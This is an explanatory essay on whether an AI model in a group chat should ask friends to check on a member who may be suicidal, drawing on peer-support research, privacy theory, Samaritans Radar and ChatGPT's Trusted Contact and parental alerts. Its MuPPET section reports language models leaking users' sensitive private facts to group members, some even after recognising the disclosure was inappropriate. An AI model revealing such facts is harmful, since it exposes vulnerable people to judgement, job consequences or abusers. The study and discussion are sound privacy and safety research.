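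The task should also be narrow. Priya can find out whether Maya is safe and, if Maya needs it, stay in contact until someone better equipped takes over. She doesn't have to work out why Maya feels like this or promise to be available every night. This limit conflicts somewhat with the weekly contact in the Youth-Nominated Support Team, but those supporters were adults who had agreed to the role and had professional support. If Maya wants regular contact afterwards, her friends can share it, and Priya can decide separately whether to take part.

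Priya needs to know whom to call before the conversation becomes too much for her. A crisis line is the obvious choice at night, or emergency services if Maya may be in immediate danger. Later it might be a relative or a doctor. One woman in Wang and colleagues' study first told a friend who was also self-harming, and the friend gently offered to tell their teacher. That led to further help, and the friend, who had problems of her own, didn't have to keep the secret alone.

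Somebody should also check on Priya. The British student only wished her teacher had asked how she was, and an assistant could ask Priya that in a short message the next day if it can write to her privately. It would be better for a person to ask. Tom has already read Maya's message, so Priya can tell him that she slept badly and keeps worrying without repeating anything Maya said on the phone. The assistant could suggest this in its original request, since it may not get another chance to write to Priya.

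Each of these conditions responds to a problem that supporters have described, but nobody has tested whether they reduce strain when an assistant makes the request. To keep the first message short, the assistant could tell the friend only that she is free to decline and what number to call. Most of the rest can wait until she has reached Maya.

### When the friends are under 18

If Maya and her friends are 15, the assistant should ask for something different. Much of the evidence of strain comes from people who were about that age when they helped. Mueller and Abrutyn argue in *To talk or not to talk* that adolescents are themselves most vulnerable to suicidal thoughts and behaviour when they have to cope with a friend's distress alone. One woman in the Australian interviews remembered being among 11-to-14-year-olds who all self-harmed and relied on each other for support. She called it a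 volatile environment that nobody should encourage.

An assistant therefore shouldn't ask a child to find out alone how much danger a friend is in. It should ask the child to bring in an adult at once and, if no adult responds, to contact a crisis line or emergency services. This fits a principle that Brolin and colleagues take from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child: adults must prevent caring responsibilities from harming a child's health or education.

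The child should have some say in which adult to tell. Klinner and colleagues interviewed some pupils whose parents dismissed mental health problems or let them become known in the community. These pupils tended to trust their teachers more than their parents or school counsellors. But a teacher is unlikely to answer at one in the morning, so the assistant may have to suggest waking a parent and explain that the child can do this without knowing exactly what is wrong.

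Teenagers will keep confiding in each other whatever an assistant does. Ross, Hart and colleagues (2012) started from that fact in *Development of key messages for adolescents*, when they sought agreement on what a basic mental health first aid course should teach young people to do for a peer. If a 15-year-old girl is already on the phone to Maya, an assistant would be wrong to tell the girl to hang up because she is too young. It can help her work out what to say next while she goes to wake her mother.

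## What a check-in request reveals about the person

A check-in request also reduces Maya's privacy, because Priya won't get out of bed at 1:05 a.m. unless she understands that something may be wrong, and Maya may not want Priya to know. Outing someone means revealing their mental state or another private fact about them to people they have not chosen to tell. Whether a request outs Maya depends largely on how the assistant learned that she might be in danger.

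### Privacy depends on who tells whom

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the view that people keep their privacy when information about them is passed on according to the norms of the setting where they shared it. Privacy in this sense doesn't require secrecy. A patient keeps her privacy when she tells her doctor she is depressed, but loses it if the doctor tells her employer.

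Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, names five things that must be known to judge a flow of information: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what condition it passes between them. She calls the condition a transmission principle, such as the person's consent or a promise of confidence. Changing any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a good friend may know all about someone's troubled marriage, but that person will be angry if the friend tells other people.

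The table applies this to Maya.

| | Maya wrote it in the group | Maya told the assistant privately | The assistant inferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who already knows | Everyone who has read the chat | Only Maya and the assistant | Perhaps only Maya |
| On what condition she shared it | Among friends, in this chat | In confidence, as she probably sees it | None, since she didn't share it |
| What a request to her friends adds | The assistant's reading of her words and a reason to act | The news that she may be in crisis | A guess about her state of mind |

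A flow of information that breaks a norm can still be justified. Nissenbaum would then ask whose interests it serves, how it affects values such as autonomy, and whether it supports the purpose of the setting. She accepts, for example, that stopping a disease from spreading may sometimes require doctors to share information against a patient's wishes. Friends presumably want to look after each other, which counts in favour of telling Priya. But Maya also needs to decide what her friends know about her, and Nissenbaum thinks the designer of an app for friends could reasonably require a person's consent before any information about them is shared.

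### When Maya says it to the group

This is the easiest case for the assistant, because Maya chose who would see her words and the request reveals only how the assistant interpreted them. Tom may have read the sentence as one of Maya's gloomy jokes, and he learns from the request that the assistant took it as a possible sign that she was suicidal.

The assistant still isn't free to do whatever it likes with her words. Putting court records online changes who can realistically read them and how easily, so Nissenbaum criticises the argument that it takes away no privacy because anyone could already read them on paper in a courthouse. She also argues that ten people who each glance at someone's shopping on ten occasions are not equivalent to one company that records all of it.

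Maya wrote her sentence for five people on a bad night. The assistant would be using it very differently if it forwarded the sentence to her sister, mentioned it to someone who joined the chat in March, or suggested a quiet hotel "given what Maya has been going through" when the friends next planned a trip. The charity Samaritans faced this objection to reusing people's words over Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted people to worrying public tweets by accounts they followed.

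Even among the five friends, the assistant can limit what it adds. It could ask Priya to ring Maya because of Maya's last message, without offering a diagnosis. It doesn't have to quote the message, because anyone who needs the details can scroll up.

### When Maya tells the assistant in private

Suppose instead that Maya wrote nothing alarming in the group but told the assistant in a one-to-one chat that she wanted to die. The assistant then posts "Please check on Maya" in the group without saying why.

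Maya's friends will realize she is in crisis almost regardless of how the request is worded, because assistants don't normally ask people to check on each other at one in the morning. Her friends will look for a reason and soon think of suicide, self-harm or some other emergency. They may also work out that she confides in a chatbot.

The request is useful partly because it reveals something about Maya. If the assistant sent everybody the same request every Sunday, it would reveal nothing about her, but Priya would have no reason to ring her tonight. A vaguer message, such as "It's been a while since you two talked", would protect Maya's privacy better but mislead Priya, who might wait until the weekend to ring, or ring without knowing to ask about suicide.

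In Nissenbaum's terms, asking the group to check on Maya changes both the audience and the condition on which she spoke. That needs a strong reason, and sadness or loneliness wouldn't be enough. Serious and immediate danger might be, as in the legal exceptions to confidentiality that apply to some professionals. Even then, the danger would be a reason to tell one person who can help, not five.

### When the assistant works it out for itself

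Maya may have told nobody how she feels. The assistant may have noticed only that her replies are shorter, that she has turned down three invitations and that she now writes mostly at night.

OpenAI already uses "safety summaries" so that ChatGPT can recognise signs of harmful intent across separate conversations as well as within one. Mental health professionals advised the company on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI describes the summaries as a way to improve ChatGPT's answers to the person concerned, and telling that person's friends would be a very different use of the same information.

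On Nissenbaum's account, a conclusion drawn from Maya's short replies could be private even though her friends can see the replies. She discusses the American retailer Target, which analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers. Those customers may have accepted that Target knew what they had bought and still been shocked that it knew about the pregnancy. She argues that the norms for ordinary purchases don't automatically apply to the sensitive fact that someone derives from them. There may even be a case for protecting the purchases more strictly because of what they can reveal.

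The assistant should treat "Maya may be suicidal" as information about suicide, even if it inferred this only from invitations and timestamps. An inference is also a weaker reason to speak up than a disclosure from Maya would be. She has had no chance to set conditions or correct a misunderstanding, and she may just be working nights. The assistant could test its guess by asking her privately how she is, without telling anyone else.

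### What outing can cost

Much of the evidence on these harms is about what people fear before anyone has found out. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental health crisis. A third said they had been afraid that the people they might have told would judge them. One respondent was embarrassed about using AI for support, which a check-in request based on a private chat could also reveal.

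Some people fear the practical consequences of telling others about their distress. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About one in five had gone to the chatbot partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant had to go into hospital. A friend who didn't know about the husband could respond to a check-in request by calling an ambulance, which could leave him without care.

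At work, the people who read a request may also make decisions about Maya's job. A manager who sees it in a Slack channel might give her project to someone else out of kindness, or remember it when choosing whom to promote. Neither survey followed people whose colleagues had found out, so neither can show how often this happens. But a worker can't make colleagues forget a message, and may find it hard to prove that it influenced a decision made months later.

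A group of friends is unlikely to be as cruel as some users of the Swedish forum were, but it may well include the person who caused the distress. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 40 per cent of respondents had turned to the chatbot after a painful event in a relationship, such as a fight with family or a partner's infidelity. One had nobody to rely on except her boyfriend, who was the problem. If an assistant asked him to check on her, it would reveal how badly he had hurt her and give him a reason to go to her home.

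A crisis can also be tied to another secret, and a check-in request can force the person to explain it even if the assistant leaves it out. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was distressed about their LGBTQ+ identity, lived in a homophobic area, and had not come out to family or friends. A request that mentioned only "a difficult time" would not have revealed the respondent's identity, but the friends would have asked what was wrong. The respondent would then have had to lie to worried friends or come out while in crisis.

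These cases come from small surveys of people who had chosen AI, and such people may worry more than most about others' reactions. The cases don't show how friends would have reacted. But an assistant might find none of these facts in the chat.

### How often models leak private information in a group

An assistant with good rules about outing still has to follow them. Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested in *MuPPET* whether language models can keep private facts out of a conversation with several people. They used a language model to write 562 group chats from seeds that people had selected. Each chat involved members of one of 11 invented teams of 20, and an assistant spoke for one employee.

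The assistant had notes about an employee that mixed a sensitive fact, such as an illness, a family responsibility or an immigration problem, with ordinary work preferences. At the end of the chat, a colleague asked a legitimate question, for instance about scheduling. A good answer would use the preference and leave out the reason. If an employee needs to avoid extra shifts because of a chronic illness, the assistant can decline the shift without mentioning the illness.

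Another language model then graded the answers, counting a leak if an answer stated the private fact or strongly implied it. This matters for a request like "Please check on Maya", which would reveal her state without naming it.

To compare groups with private conversations, the researchers gave the models the same material but varied whether the whole group or only the colleague who had asked the question would see the answer. Both versions included a note about who should not learn the sensitive information, which made the test easier than many real situations.

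| Model | Leaks in one-to-one conversations | Leaks in groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.22% | 26.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.88% | 23.46% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.99% | 63.35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.50% | 60.87% |

GPT-5.5 leaked almost twice as often in groups, and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than twice as often. Llama 3.1 8B was the only one of the seven models to do better in groups, but the improvement was slight and it leaked in most conversations either way. The smaller models did worst overall, which is a problem for anyone who would run one on their own computer to keep sensitive conversations private.

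Groups are harder partly because the assistant can make more mistakes. With *N* recipients and *K* private facts, it has *N* × *K* combinations to get right. For Maya's five friends and three private facts, that is 15 combinations, and a mistake on any one counts as a leak.

Ruzzetti and colleagues then removed the note about who should not be told and tried two kinds of defence. One added privacy instructions at three levels of strictness. The other, PrivacyChecker, made the model reason about privacy in explicit steps before answering. They also measured usefulness, counting an answer as useful if it used at least one of the employee's relevant preferences or constraints.

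| Model | Defence | Answers that leaked | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 49.0% | 82.0% |
| | Strictest instructions | 9.3% | 65.8% |
| | PrivacyChecker | 12.9% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 39.1% | 74.9% |
| | Strictest instructions | 9.2% | 65.8% |
| | PrivacyChecker | 17.9% | 73.7% |

The defences clearly help these two models, but about one answer in eleven still leaked under the strictest instructions, and the answers became less useful. Smaller models had leak rates of 51 to 58 per cent under the same instructions. PrivacyChecker cut those rates to between 22 and 40 per cent, but it also made the answers less useful.

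The researchers looked for the causes of the leaks by asking the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was taking part, who already knew the secret and whether it would be appropriate to tell the group. The Llama models often lost track of the participants. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly either misjudged what was appropriate to tell the whole group or answered every question correctly and still revealed the secret.

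That last result suggests that an assistant may reveal Maya's private messages even when it can recognize that it shouldn't. A firmer protection is to deny it access to those messages when it writes to the group, as OpenAI did by leaving personal memory out of ChatGPT's group chats. But then the assistant can't warn Maya's friends about anything she told it in private, however serious.

MuPPET can't show how often an assistant would out someone in Maya's position. It includes no suicidal crises and no groups of friends or relatives, whose norms are less explicit than those of an office. The conversations are in English and probably tidier than real ones, and Maya's group is much smaller than a team of 20. The test also counts every disclosure of the sensitive fact as a failure, though telling one friend might be the right decision in an emergency. A model that scored perfectly might therefore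 stay silent when Maya needs help.

### Most alarms could be false

An assistant can also reveal something about a person that isn't true. To see how often this might happen, suppose a detector reads a week of messages from 10,000 people, 15 of whom are in crisis. It flags 90 per cent of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99 per cent of everyone else unflagged (its specificity). These figures are invented and generous, and no real product has them.

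The detector finds about 13 of the 15 people in crisis (0.90 × 15 = 13.5). It also raises false alarms about 1 per cent of the other 9,985, or about 100 people. So only about 12 per cent of the roughly 113 people whose friends get a request are in crisis. The detector is rarely wrong about any one person, but so many people are not in crisis that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

The figure of 15 in 10,000 comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when something is rare. It also acknowledged that its system has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. The 0.15 per cent therefore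 measures how many users have worrying conversations, and some of them may not be in danger.

The rate in group chats could be quite different. It could be lower, because people may be less willing to write about suicide in front of five friends than alone with a chatbot. But OpenAI counted only explicit signs of planning or intent, and Maya's message contains neither. A detector would have to flag vaguer remarks to catch messages like hers, and those are more common and easier to misread. Friends also exaggerate and make dark jokes, so the specificity could easily be below 99 per cent.

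The next table keeps the invented detector and changes only the number of people in crisis.

| People in crisis per 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | About 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 15 | About 13 | 100 | 12% |
| 150 | 135 | 99 | 58% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, because almost everyone is still not in crisis. If the detector's errors were independent from week to week, about four in ten people who were never in crisis would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the detector would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as those with a bleak sense of humour. That would spare many others but be worse for the people it flagged.

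A false alarm in a private reply is a minor nuisance. The assistant asks whether someone is thinking about suicide, she replies that she was talking about her exam, and nobody else hears of it. If the assistant has asked her friends to check on her, she has to convince them too, and "I'm fine" won't be enough because people in crisis also write that. Friends who have responded to several false alarms may also be slower to call when the danger is real.

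Even a 12 per cent chance of a suicidal crisis is a good reason for an assistant to ask Maya about it, and a clear statement that she wants to die tonight would make danger much more likely than that. But the arithmetic does mean that the assistant should need more evidence before it tells other people than before it writes to Maya herself.

### Whether people would tell an assistant less

If Maya knows that the assistant might contact her friends, she may stop telling it how she feels. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about medicine. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or avoid seeing them, so confidentiality protects their health as well as their feelings.

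People who confide in chatbots often do so because they don't want to tell anyone they know. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 62.4 per cent had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, and 53.0 per cent because they feared judgement or misunderstanding. Far fewer did so because professional help was too expensive (30.7 per cent) or would take too long (29.2 per cent). Most were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Only 40.1 per cent had nobody they trusted to talk to, which means that many of the others had someone and chose not to tell them.

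Ajmani and colleagues found the same two fears, though fewer people mentioned them. About a quarter of their respondents didn't want to be a burden, compared with the third who feared judgement. Another 32 per cent had no professional or friend available at the time. The difference is probably due in part to the question format. Ajmani and colleagues asked people for reasons in their own words, while Varadarajan and colleagues offered a list, and it's easier to tick a reason than to think of one.

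A check-in request would cause what these people were trying to avoid. It wakes Priya because of Maya, just after Maya has written that everyone would be better off without her. Some people in her position would probably keep quiet if they knew this could happen.

The people at most risk may have the weakest preference for being referred to crisis resources or another person. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Three replies kept the conversation going, and three offered crisis resources or a handoff to a human. The researchers scored the difference between the two sets' average ranks, with a positive score meaning a preference for resources or a handoff. The score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among people who had such thoughts, and 0.07 among those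 with at least two signs of high risk.

A score near zero means that the last group had no clear preference on average, not that they would refuse help or hide their thoughts. Opinions were also sharply divided on being connected to a human at once, which 21.8 per cent of all participants ranked first and 24.8 per cent ranked last. Neither survey asked about a message to friends, which could be less frightening than contact from a stranger at a crisis service, or much more embarrassing. All the participants already used AI for support, so the surveys miss people who would never confide in a chatbot.

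Some fears of being a burden may also be mistaken. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments by Zhao and Epley in which people underestimated how willing others were to help and how good helping would make those helpers feel. Those experiments didn't involve suicidal crises, and a friend who talks to Maya until three in the morning may well feel burdened. Still, Maya is more likely to find out that Priya wants to help if they talk.

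An assistant can encourage that without telling Priya anything. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of then contacting someone they trusted (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no such association. The survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, because people with good friends may be more likely both to mention them to a chatbot and to call them. In Ajmani and colleagues' survey, 18 per cent of respondents talked to a peer after using the chatbot, and none reported calling a helpline.

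If Maya is still answering in private, the assistant could ask who she would find easiest to talk to and help her write that person a short message. Maya might send Priya "Bad night, can you ring me?" and leave out everything else. She would decide who finds out and how much they learn, and Priya would know that Maya wants the call.

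## Asking for consent beforehand, in the moment or not at all

If Maya writes to Priya herself, she has clearly agreed to the contact. If the assistant writes instead, Maya may have agreed weeks ago that it could tell someone about a crisis, she may agree tonight, or the assistant may write without asking her.

In 2014, a British charity tried sending alerts without consent. OpenAI now runs two systems that depend on an earlier agreement, one for adults and one for teenagers and their parents. The table compares these three systems with the two things an assistant could do while a participant is distressed.

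| Arrangement | What goes in | Who decides | What the other person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samaritans Radar | Public tweets by everyone a subscriber followed | A program that matched keywords | An email with a link to the tweet |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | An adult's own conversations with ChatGPT | The user in advance, then a program and human reviewers | A notice that suicide came up, with nothing from the chat |
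| ChatGPT's alerts to parents | A teenager's conversations, once the family has linked accounts | A program and human reviewers | A notice that the child may have written about suicide or self-harm |
| Asking Maya at the time | Whatever she has just written | Maya | Whatever she agrees to share |
| A check-in request without asking her | The group chat, and perhaps private chats | The assistant | A request to contact her |

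### Nine days of Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British helpline charity, knew of people who had killed themselves after tweeting about suicide and getting no reply. On 29 October 2014 it launched Radar, a free Twitter add-on meant to give people a second chance to see a worrying tweet from someone they knew.

*Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, Responsible Data's case study of the project, explains that the program searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases drawn from Cardiff University research, such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and some advice on how to help. If a subscriber followed 400 accounts, the program monitored all 400 without notifying the people who held them. The charity's website assured subscribers that the people they followed wouldn't find out.

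Samaritans thought this was acceptable because the tweets were public. Its director of communications, Sophie Borromeo, told the Guardian that only the subscriber saw the alerts, and that the subscriber could have seen the tweets anyway.

Many people with mental health problems disagreed. Someone with a few dozen followers who posts a tweet at three in the morning can reasonably expect almost nobody to read it, but Radar could alert their followers. Not all of those followers were friends. A former Samaritans volunteer asked how people would feel if a stalker received an alert each time they were in crisis. Others used Twitter to talk to people with similar problems and weren't asking anyone to rescue them. They expected to start censoring themselves and lose support they already had.

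People could opt out of Radar only if they knew it existed and wrote to Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, to say they didn't want to be monitored. The charity had designed this option for organisations that often tweeted the trigger phrases, and extended it to individuals after the complaints began.

Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later for any stress it had caused, and acknowledged that it should have consulted more widely. It closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted the data.

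By then the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, had written to Samaritans. Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO*, a blog post by a critic of Radar, reproduces the letter of 19 December 2014 in full. Samaritans had argued that it was not responsible for the data passing through the app. The ICO disagreed, because the charity had decided what Radar was for and how it worked. The ICO also thought some flagged tweets very probably contained information about mental health, which the law protected more strictly than ordinary data.

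The ICO also rejected the argument about public tweets. An organisation that collects public information still has to treat people fairly, and few Twitter users would have expected certain words to trigger an email from Samaritans about their state of mind. People also take an email from a respected charity more seriously than the tweet it links to. An assistant's request would likewise make the group take Maya's sentence more seriously.

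Accuracy was another problem. According to media reports mentioned in the letter, only 4 per cent of the alerts were genuine, compared with 12 per cent for the hypothetical detector in the false-alarm arithmetic. Samaritans had tested the app on many people, but most had some connection with the project and many wanted it to succeed. The ICO concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law, though it had received no complaint showing that anyone had been harmed.

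Radar ran too briefly to show whether its alerts led anyone to help, but it does show how people may react when they learn that a program has been watching them for signs of suicide. Maya's position is better because she can see that the assistant is in the chat and she knows the other five members. But joining a chat with an assistant that helps plan weekends isn't the same as agreeing that it may tell people she seems suicidal.

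### Choosing someone in advance

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional feature that lets an adult name one other adult as their contact. Suppose Maya had used it in June to name Priya.

Maya would have entered Priya's name and email address in ChatGPT's settings, perhaps added a phone number, and ticked a consent box. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to talk to the person first and agree on what kind of check-in would suit them both. Maya could have told Priya, for example, that she'd prefer a phone call to a text, which no assistant could learn from a chat about weekend plans.

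Priya would then have received an invitation explaining the role and had a week to accept. If she had declined or not replied, Maya could have chosen someone else. Priya could also have left the role at any time after accepting. Both of them would have agreed beforehand, unlike a friend who gets a check-in request at 1:05 a.m.

Suppose Maya tells ChatGPT that she wants to die. If OpenAI's automated system judges this a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns Maya that OpenAI may notify her contact, Priya. It also encourages Maya to write to Priya herself and suggests ways to begin. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, if a user doesn't get this warning, the conversation won't go to a human reviewer and OpenAI won't notify the contact.

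After the warning, a small team of trained people reviews the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, ChatGPT notifies Priya by email, text message, WhatsApp or a message in the app. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* describes a short first message saying that the user may be going through a difficult time and encouraging the contact to check in. The contact can then open a fuller notice explaining that the user discussed suicide.

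Priya would see none of the conversation, but OpenAI's sample notice tells the contact that the system may have misread the person's feelings and that the contact isn't responsible for the person's safety, and it links to advice. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives much the same advice as QPR and warns contacts not to make the person feel guilty about the people who love them. It ends with how to arrange the next conversation.

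This design avoids several of the problems with a request to a group. Maya has chosen one person, who knows that checking in is up to her and has had time to think about whether she can do it. If Maya is on bad terms with an ex-boyfriend who writes in the chat every day, she doesn't nominate him.

### Where advance consent runs out

The feature would have done nothing about Maya's WhatsApp message to her friends, because it responds only to what a user discusses with ChatGPT. It also works only in personal accounts, so if Maya's friends were colleagues who used @ChatGPT in a workspace, the company's account would have no trusted contacts.

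Timing is another weakness. If the review takes an hour, Priya's phone may buzz at two in the morning, while she's asleep. The sample notice says OpenAI "recently" detected a conversation, so when Priya reads it at breakfast, she can't tell whether Maya wrote ten minutes ago or before midnight. Maya can name only one contact, so ChatGPT has no one else to notify. OpenAI repeatedly warns users not to rely on the feature alone for their safety.

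OpenAI suggests that if Priya can't reach Maya, she consider asking another trusted person who might be able to check. That's sensible, but Maya agreed only to Priya's involvement, and Priya might pick the sister Maya has been hiding her depression from. When they first talk about the role, Maya could name a second person or rule someone out.

Users also can't remove a contact discreetly. ChatGPT tells people when a user removes them, and replacing one contact with another means removing the first. Someone who wants to remove a controlling partner may decide it's safer to leave him in place.

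A harder question is which of Maya's wishes should count if she changes her mind. In June she wanted Priya to know, but tonight she reads the warning and writes, "Please don't tell her." Philosophers call an agreement meant to override one's own later wishes a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Focus groups give some reason to respect the earlier choice. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside describes groups she and her colleagues held with people who had been suicidal. Participants liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly.

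But Maya knows things tonight that she didn't know in June. She and Priya may have quarrelled, or Priya may be in hospital herself. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, but its help pages don't explain whether this stops a notice already under review. It would help if ChatGPT asked at that point whether someone else would be better. Maya could then correct an outdated choice without giving up all help from other people.

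### How many people use it, and whether it works

OpenAI told NPR in September 2026 that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. None of the users NPR checked with, including the reporter and her editor, had received a notice about it. When a colleague opened a new account, ChatGPT didn't mention the feature during set-up. When she asked about the feature directly, ChatGPT first suggested she was thinking of another app.

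OpenAI said ChatGPT may suggest choosing a contact to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and is in serious distress. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would prefer to offer all users this option before any emergency. Her approach fits advance consent better, because someone who first hears of the feature during a crisis must choose a contact in the middle of it and then wait for that person to accept.

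The feature may also miss the people who most need it. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, told NPR that people who have never spoken about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. Nominating a contact means asking someone for help, which is hard for a person who feels like a burden, as Maya seems to. A user who already talks openly to Priya may sign up easily but need the feature less.

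In its announcement and help pages, OpenAI concedes that notices can be wrong but gives no error rate. The pages also don't report how many contacts got in touch after a notice, how quickly, or how the users felt about it. Lockman hopes the feature will help some people, but wants to see research before she believes it saves lives. In a useful study, ChatGPT would invite a random selection of users to choose a contact, and researchers would compare them with users who weren't invited. The researchers would also have to ask users whether they had become more guarded.

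NDTV raised the worry that users would become less honest with ChatGPT. Samir Parikh, an Indian psychiatrist it interviewed, was concerned instead that a therapist judges when and how to involve another person, ideally always with consent. Trusted Contact obtains consent, but weeks or months earlier, and a reviewer who has never met Maya makes the final decision. NDTV also asked whether reviewers abroad would understand how people in India talk about distress. Human review may well catch obvious mistakes, such as flagging a user who was quoting song lyrics, but it doesn't give the reviewer a therapist's knowledge of the user.

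OpenAI has continued to change the feature. Its announcement in May referred to conversations about self-harm, while its help pages now refer to suicide. If the new wording reflects a change in practice, someone who injures herself without wanting to die may no longer trigger a notice. OpenAI has also added WhatsApp as a way to reach a contact. In September the feature still didn't work in voice conversations, though OpenAI was working on it.

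### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of a system for teenagers that OpenAI launched in September 2025. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the child seems to be in serious danger. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* explains that the alerts exist because some teenagers turn to ChatGPT during hard moments, and parents need to know if something may be seriously wrong.

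According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens*, a trained team reviews flagged cases, and OpenAI can contact the police or emergency services if no parent responds. That would make teenagers an exception to the general practice Saltz and Leibowicz described, in which companies did not refer cases of self-harm to the police. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* (2025) reported that teenagers can turn off the controls, although a parent is alerted when a child disconnects the accounts.

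Meta introduced a similar feature in February 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* describes Instagram alerts that tell parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for certain suicide-related terms.

OpenAI's alerts to parents are the best available evidence on how such a system performs, because outside testers have examined them. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers at the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert.

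Accounts that the institute had used for weeks did produce alerts, but only four. The first account sent 990 messages, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant crisis resources. It produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. A later account sent 450 messages, 251 of them serious by the same standard, and also produced two alerts. Both came within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither gave the time of the conversation.

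The institute suspects that the system responds more to a history of worrying messages than to the severity of a single one. If that's right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis for the first time without triggering an alert. But four alerts are too few to establish this, and the testers also changed other things between the short conversations and the long series.

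OpenAI disputes the results. In the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026), a spokesperson argued that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and then added this to a help page. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. It didn't break the results down by how long each account had been linked, so outsiders can't tell how much of the failure the delay explains. Both sides also have interests here, since Common Sense Media sponsored a new California law that its report finds ChatGPT would fail to meet, and the institute receives some of its money from the OpenAI Foundation.

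The test treats every missing alert as a failure, which may be too simple. One of its invented teenagers is a 14-year-old girl whose mother is dead and who lives with an abusive father. One of the testers' messages warned that the writer's father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. Alerting him could have put a real girl in more danger. She would have needed the system to reach a different adult, such as a teacher or a child protection worker, and someone would have had to ask her who was safe.

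California will require some of these alerts from July 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that companies that run companion chatbots will have to notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm.

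National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that companies must have a plan for "a credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The law covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts certain educational and workplace chatbots. An assistant that mostly helps teenagers plan weekends in a group chat might or might not be covered. Even if it is covered, the law requires notice to parents, who have legal responsibility for the child, so it doesn't support telling a 15-year-old's classmates.

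### Asking Maya tonight

If Maya never chose a contact but is still answering, the assistant can ask her who she wants it to contact. Research on safety planning suggests how to ask. A safety plan is a list of coping strategies and contacts that someone makes with a practitioner to use before, during and after a suicidal crisis.

McGleenan, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Co‐Produced Practice Framework to Support Personalised Safety Planning*, interviewed 11 British adults who had been suicidal and then held workshops with 16 practitioners. Most interviewees wanted family or friends to be part of the plan, but only after discussing who would be involved and how. Some had nobody they could involve, or nobody they wanted to. The interviewees also disliked the idea of handing a partner the finished plan, and thought anyone who was going to help should be involved throughout.

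The participants worried about their friends and relatives too. They wanted supporters to have support of their own, and one suggested peer groups where people could talk without feeling guilty about the effect on their family. So Maya may find it easier to agree to a call if the assistant tells her that Priya is free to refuse and has someone to talk to afterwards.

The 11 participants, nine of them women, were all receiving help from a voluntary organisation. They were talking about plans that a person makes with a practitioner, often over several conversations, which an assistant can't reproduce at one in the morning. But they wanted to be involved in such decisions however severe the crisis was, which is a reason not to assume that Maya is too distressed to be asked.

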